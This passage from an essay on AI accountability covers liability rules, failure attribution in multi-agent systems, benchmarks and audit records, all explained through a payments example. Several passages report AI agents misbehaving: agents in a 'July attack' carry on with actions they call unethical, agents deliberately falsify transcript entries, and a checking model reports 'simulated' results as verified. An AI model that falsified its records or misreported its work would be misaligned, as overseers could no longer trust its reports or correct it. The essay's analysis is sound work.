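| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |

Adding two members to a loop of three closes the gap, even though nobody can predict better than before. The problem of many hands suggests instead that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people take part.

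Even if we accept the foreseeability bound, one step in the proof doesn't follow. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that the members can predict the outcome only with a limited probability because they share only limited information about what an autonomous AI member will do. But information, in the mathematical sense, measures how much evidence improves on the guess someone would make without it. If the loop pays the supplier in 99% of runs, the approver can predict a payment with 99% probability while knowing nothing about the planner's reasoning, and three people in that position could easily fill all the shares.

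A formula in the paper's appendix allows for this by limiting the probability to the outcome's base rate (how often it happens anyway) plus an amount that depends on the information. For a rare harm with a base rate of 5%, three members with no useful information could together account for at most 0.15. So an unpredictable AI system may well leave people unable to foresee a rare harm, as Matthias feared, but the threshold of 1 − 1/*n* doesn't follow.

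The theorem also leaves out the people who built the loop. It covers the case where someone outside the loop acts differently while the members keep the same ways of responding. But a programmer can change those ways of responding, and a director can decide not to run the system. OpenAI made choices of this kind before the July attack.

Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of members and cite an existing legal rule as a precedent.

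### Paying for harm without finding who decided

Suppose our company also uses its system to collect debts, and the system takes $12,000 from the account of a bakery that owes nothing. One firm trained the model, another sold the scaffold, and our company ran the system.

Under joint and several liability, if several defendants are liable for a harm that a court can't divide, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The bakery could collect all $12,000 from our company, which could then try to recover part of it from the other two. The court wouldn't have to work out which component settled the withdrawal. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule in support of completeness, because it makes someone liable for every part of the loss. But the rule contradicts their foreseeability bound, since a defendant may owe the whole amount even if it could have predicted little of the harm.

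The rule helps victims most when one defendant is bankrupt or hard to sue. It also gives each firm a reason to check the others before working with them. But it can be unfair to a rich defendant that contributed little to the harm. It also applies only to defendants who are already liable on some other ground, so if all three firms took reasonable care and nothing else makes them liable, the bakery gets nothing.

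Strict liability fills that gap by requiring payment without proof of fault. American law already applies it to some products, owners of dangerous animals and unusually dangerous activities. The bakery would have to show that the system caused its loss, but not that anyone was careless. List recommends strict liability for owners or operators as a fallback where an AI system can't itself be a responsible agent.

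Strict liability has an advantage when harms are hard to predict. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an undiscovered fault in a company's AI system will cost outsiders $300,000, an average of $6,000 a year. An annual check costing $4,000 would find the fault in time. Under negligence law, the company might skip the check and hope that nobody could prove it should have known about the fault. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm either way, so the check would save it money on average.

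The drawback is that a company may have to pay even if it did everything right, which can discourage useful activities as well as dangerous ones. Still, our company chose to run the system, profits from it and can buy insurance, while the bakery had no say. These are good reasons to make the company pay, but they don't show that it did anything wrong.

Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility is easier to trace than Matthias feared. Whoever receives an output, he says, is responsible for accepting and acting on it, because they could have refused. A language model only makes recommendations, so responsibility passes to the AI agent that carries them out and ultimately to the agent's owner. In the bakery case, this makes our company responsible. But if we stopped one step before the owner in the payments system,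 we would hold the approver responsible, who could always refuse but often lacked the information to know when she should. We need to apply Burgess's principle all the way to the owner, or it will create moral crumple zones.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't liable for a discount its website chatbot had wrongly promised a customer. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

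California has since written a similar answer into law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

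TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that the bill might in effect create strict liability, because it would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill left the grounds for liability unchanged and removed only a theoretical defence. According to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the Senate later clarified that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

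These exceptions still allow much of Matthias's argument. Our company couldn't tell the court that the system took the bakery's money by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen that it would. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill "seeks to foreclose" the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, which is hard to reconcile with the final text. Courts will have to distinguish the barred defence from the permitted one.

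The law may change few results, because according to the same analysis, nobody had tested the autonomy defence in court. But it saves victims from having to argue about whether a program can be to blame, and it discourages companies from blaming the program. It is also fairer to careful companies than strict liability, because the bakery still has to prove negligence or some other ground for its claim. However, it doesn't help victims of accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

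Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models. Civil liability could work even if no one can identify a component that made the decision, but serious crimes would usually still require a guilty state of mind.

### Could the AI system itself be responsible?

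List thinks an artificial system could be responsible for its actions if it met three conditions. It must be a moral agent, able to judge which of its choices are right and respond appropriately to those judgments. It must have the information needed to make the judgments, or reasonable access to it. And it must have enough control over what it does.

The planner had the relevant information, because retrieval gave it the suspension record. It also had some control, since it could have proposed nothing. Moral agency is the hardest condition to assess. Some of the AI agents in the July attack wrote that their actions were unethical and continued anyway. People also do things they believe are wrong, so these failures don't prove that the agents lacked the capacity for moral agency.

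Even if the planner were responsible, it couldn't repay the bakery. List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. Money or insurance would have to back this up. The bakery would then know whom to sue, and the company would have to arrange the funds before anything went wrong. If insurers charged more for riskier systems, their prices would also encourage safety.

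A transfer of responsibility can be unfair. Robert Sparrow, in a passage about autonomous weapons that List quotes, objects to making an officer "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". The same objection would apply if our company named the accounts employee as the planner's representative. It is much weaker against the company, which could refuse the responsibility by not running the system.

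List also argues that people can be responsible for what an AI system does because they operate it, authorise its use or design it. In the payments system, these roles belong roughly to the approver, the finance director and the programmers. They may all have acted reasonably, so even their combined responsibility may not be enough to account for what the system did.

### Blaming people and AI together

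Whether the company deserves blame is a separate question from compensation and insurance. Storrs-Fox argues that a group of humans and AI agents can sometimes deserve it. A dog that dirties a carpet isn't guilty of anything, because it can't understand moral matters, and many philosophers think the same is true of current AI. A company can understand moral matters through its human members, but Storrs-Fox argues that it is to blame for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to that action. In a mixed group, this requires humans to play the right part in bringing the action about.

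Storrs-Fox argues that we may not be able to avoid this condition by blaming only the humans as a group, because they may not form a group agent of their own. The left-handed employees of a company don't form a group agent, because only the company as a whole coordinates them. If AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees, the left-handed employees still wouldn't form one. The only group agent to blame may be the mixed group of humans and AI agents.

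This view explains why a company could deserve blame even when each person's fault was small, as in the infected blood scandal. It also gives companies an awkward incentive to remove people from their systems. If our company removed the approver, the payments system might become less blameworthy because no human took part in its payments. Storrs-Fox would therefore require AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups. Another answer is that the company can be blameworthy for the human decision to remove the approver.

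Simply keeping a human in the system wouldn't be enough. An approver who has to rush through invoices is part of the group, but she has little chance to apply her moral understanding to any one payment. Storrs-Fox's article doesn't specify which roles humans must fill. For the payments system, a reasonable minimum would be for the approver to see the reviewers' objections and have time to consider them before the money leaves.

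## Auditing a system with many deciding parts

An auditor can examine a single model, the whole system or the organisation that runs it, and could miss the cause of a bad payment by choosing the wrong one. For example, the auditor can check whether the approver sees the reviewers' objections and how long she has to consider them, but testing the models will not show either.

### What an auditor can examine

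Testing the planner by itself can show whether it overlooks suspension records or misreads contracts. A developer can run such tests before selling the model, so every customer benefits. But these tests don't cover the voting rule, the resubmission code or the approver's screen, which aren't part of the model. A model may also behave differently among other models, as Vaid's experiments on cheating showed.

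An auditor who runs test invoices through a safe copy of the whole system can catch these problems. But the results apply only to the version tested, and an approver who knows about the test may be more careful than usual. The test also can't show whether a manager saw the same results six months ago and left the resubmission code running.

To find that out, the auditor has to examine the organisation, including who may change the scaffold, who received the test results and how many invoices the approver has to clear in an hour. This audit relies on documents and interviews, but managers may sincerely describe a check that their software never carries out.

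The investigation of the July attack shows how much an audit's scope matters. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the AI agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The agreement left out how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. As a result, the most detailed independent account covers the AI agents much more thoroughly than the company, which could have prevented the attack.

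*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an AI agent is sometimes "the wrong causal unit" and advises engineers to rule out faults in the scoring software and computer environment before blaming the agent. They can do this by changing the agent, the scaffold or the environment while keeping the rest the same, much like the replacement test for goals.

### The decisive error

Failure attribution means finding from a trace which component, at which step, made a task fail. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state this formally. For each step *i*, imagine correcting it and letting the rest of the run unfold from there. Let Δ(*i*) be 1 if the run then succeeds and 0 if it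 still fails. The decisive step is

*i*\* = min{*i* : Δ(*i*) = 1}

Suppose the packaging firm invoices our company for 400 crates but delivers only 300. At $30 a crate, the company owes $9,000, and the run succeeds only if the company pays that amount. In this version of the system, the approver's screen shows the warehouse count and lets her correct the payment.

| Step | What happened | Would correcting this step alone have led to the right payment? |
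|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval fetched the contract and a warehouse entry for 300 crates | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | The planner used the invoice's figure of 400 and proposed $12,000 | Yes |
| 3, 4, 5 | All three reviewers approved | No, the other two votes would still have passed the proposal |
| 6 | The approver clicked "approve" without changing the amount | Yes |
| 7 | The payment tool sent $12,000 | Nothing to correct |

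Two steps meet the test, and the planner's is the decisive error because it came first. The result leaves out the approver, who had both figures in front of her. It also leaves out the reviewers, although all three contributed by the NESS test.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that several steps may meet the test, and choose the earliest because that is the standard benchmark's rule. This makes sense for an engineer, since a better planner would keep the error from reaching anyone else. The rule is less suited to assigning responsibility, because people and models whose job is to catch mistakes always act after the mistake, and it will tend to overlook them.

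*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was explicitly responsible for catching an error and missed it, the paper attributes the failure to that component. In our example, the company could still have paid the right amount until the approver clicked, so the decisive step is hers. Two auditors using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact in the trace and still name different culprits. This rule seems fair if the approver had the warehouse count and time to read it, but it would make her a moral crumple zone if she had 12 seconds and an uninformative screen.

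When no single correction would be enough, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one example, three AI agents had to find a missing character in a short program. The first fetched incomplete definitions from the web, the second passed them on unchecked, and the third made up an answer. Correcting either of the first two steps would have only partly solved the problem, so the paper identifies the made-up answer as decisive. Instead of rerunning the system, the method had a language model predict how each corrected run would end, then scored the predicted answer by its similarity to the right one. The paper presents the method as an aid to diagnosis and warns against using it to assign accountability automatically.

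### How often AI tools find it

The first benchmark for failure attribution, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs of systems that answer questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. In 58 runs, an orchestrator (a model that directs the others) led a fixed team called Magentic-One. In the other 126, a system called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for each question. For each run, experts labelled the component responsible for the failure and the decisive step.

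Two benchmarks from 2026 make the task more realistic. TraceElephant, by Chen and colleagues, has 220 failures and records what each component received as well as what it produced. LongRCA Bench, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, has 1,140 failures from programming, travel planning and web tasks. Its runs average 156 steps, and the decisive error typically comes 48 steps before the end.

| Benchmark | Method | Right component | Right step |
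|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Give a model the whole trace at once | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | Give a model the whole trace at once | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | An AI agent that searches the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | The same, with parts of the run replayed | 66.7% | 33.3% |
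| LongRCA Bench | Best existing method | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| LongRCA Bench | Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The CaptainAgent runs are so short that random guessing finds the right step 19.1% of the time, and the simplest method did worse than that. Liao and colleagues improved on this method by mapping which earlier steps each step took information from, then tracing the final mistake backwards. The TraceElephant scores come from tests in which the tool had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the two methods found the right step in 26.1% and 27.6% of cases.

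Finding the component at fault is easier than finding the step, but component scores can make a method look better than it is. On LongRCA Bench, someone who always named the component most often at fault for each kind of task would be right 40.3% of the time, only about 11 points below the 51.1% in the table.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures with a known cause, so it doesn't have to rely on experts' opinions. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the run only if the error makes it fail. This produced 12,326 failures. Because each failure starts from one planted error, the benchmark can't be used to measure how often real failures have several causes.

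The original benchmark is also flawed because its labels only let experts attribute a failure to an AI agent, even when the scaffold supplied the final answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found from the benchmark's traces that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs crashed when a content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no model had produced. The experts had attributed 21 of the 25 failures to a component other than the orchestrator, usually the one that browsed the web. They may have been right that those runs were already going wrong, but they had no way to record the scaffold's part.

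Wang and colleagues also had an AI model read 95 failed runs in full, 88 of them from Who&When. In 68 of the 95, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no AI agent acted on it. In one run, a checking model noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. No one checked whether human readers would agree with the model's readings, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the pattern resembles the unsigned warehouse entry that one reviewer noticed and the system did not act on.

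### When experts disagree

The benchmarks assume that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with three hired experts who had between five and more than ten years of relevant experience. Each expert read 289 traces and marked every step that helped cause the failure. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. Exactly two marked another 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%.

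The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of how the task should have gone. One might expect an AI agent to search the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code. In our example, an auditor might fault the planner for not asking about the missing crates, or might think that counting crates was the reviewers' job. Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened if someone had corrected that step, and that depends on what they would have done instead.

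Some of this disagreement may come from the study's design, since In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guidance about what a correct run looks like. But annotators with written rules also disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs a detailed definition, and when two of them labelled the same failure, they chose the same component 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of these pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. A tool marked wrong on such a benchmark may have chosen a step that another competent person would have chosen.

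In and colleagues conclude that the low scores in earlier work reflect the benchmarks, not the models. When they asked models for a ranked list of likely steps, the best model scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones. A score of 1 would match the experts' ranking perfectly, and random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. Their conclusion is reasonable for short runs, but on long ones even the best model was far from agreeing with the experts.

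These findings count against the idea that every failure has one deciding component, but they don't show that nothing decided. From anyone's perspective, the company would have paid $9,000 if the approver had corrected the amount. She and the planner both determined the amount paid, so a report that named only one of them would be incomplete. An auditor would do better to list every step whose correction would have changed the outcome and state what the correction would have been. The company can then decide separately which step is cheapest to fix and who failed in their duty.

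### How far to trust the record

All these methods assume that the trace is accurate and that someone can read it. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. AI models did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

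GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model that read the transcripts, was also one of the two models involved in the attack. It often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no case in which the model lied, but wasn't confident of having been able to notice one. Using a model to audit its own work creates a conflict of interest, so an auditor who does this should at least have a different developer's model read a sample.

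METR estimates that the AI agents also deliberately falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, though it might have missed subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

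That check worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records. Our company can likewise compare its traces with the bank's statements and the warehouse's books. It can also keep the log where the planner and the reviewers don't have permission to change it.

People should make the final judgment about fault, especially when someone could lose their job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing the automated finding separately from the attribution a person signs. It adds that combining several AI readers does not by itself make the result reliable. The signature can become a formality if the person signing has only the AI's summary.

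### Who must keep records and supervise

Laws and official guidance mostly give duties to organisations, so regulators don't have to identify a single deciding component before they can act.

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest rules cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether people are creditworthy. The provider of such a system must design it to log events automatically and let people oversee it effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

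This is better than just requiring a human approver, because a provider that designs an uninformative screen has failed in its own duty. Our company built its payments system for its own use, so it would be both provider and deployer. But paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so most of these duties probably wouldn't apply.

The Act originally set most duties for high-risk systems to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and the Council backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether the high-risk duties bind a company today depends on whether the delay became law. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Act therefore makes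 one company responsible for the model and others, or sometimes the same one, responsible for the system.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit what their AI agents can access, decide which actions need human approval, check that this approval remains effective, and divide responsibility clearly among their own teams, outside suppliers and users. The organisation that deploys the agents is answerable, as are the people within it to whom it has assigned particular duties. The framework addresses AI agents more specifically than the EU's rules do, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

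In the United States, Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before those standards exist. These voluntary commitments make the developer answerable as an organisation. An auditor at OpenAI could ask who knew about the message boards in May, which METR's agreement did not cover. But the commitments don't cover a company like ours that builds its own system from a developer's models.

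### What a trace needs to contain

These duties won't help much if the logs contain only each component's outputs. Chen and colleagues found that removing the components' inputs from a trace cut their tool's success at finding the right step from 30% to 19%. They also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers can't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. The table lists entries that would let an auditor reconstruct the overpayment for the crates.

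| What the auditor needs to know | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the action | The component, the version of its model, prompt or code, and whether a model, a person or the scaffold produced the output | The planner proposed $12,000 on its first attempt |
| Who could have stopped it | Each component's powers at that step, the aggregation rule, and every vote, including votes on earlier versions of the proposal | Two approvals were enough, and the approver could refuse or correct the amount |
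| What each one knew | The exact input each component received, anything retrieval found that the scaffold left out, and what the approver's screen showed and for how long | The screen showed 300 crates delivered, and she approved after nine seconds |

The entry for who produced each output would have revealed the crashes that Wang and colleagues found in Who&When. The record of earlier votes would show that the code had resubmitted the proposal, whereas an auditor who saw only the last vote would think the reviewers had approved it straight away. A company could use the time on screen to blame an approver for a workload that the company had set, so the log should also record how many requests were waiting for her.

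A trace of one run leaves out the programmers and the finance director, who may have decided more than anyone it includes. Each entry in the trace should therefore link to a record of who last changed the relevant rule, prompt or screen, when they changed it, and which test results they had seen.
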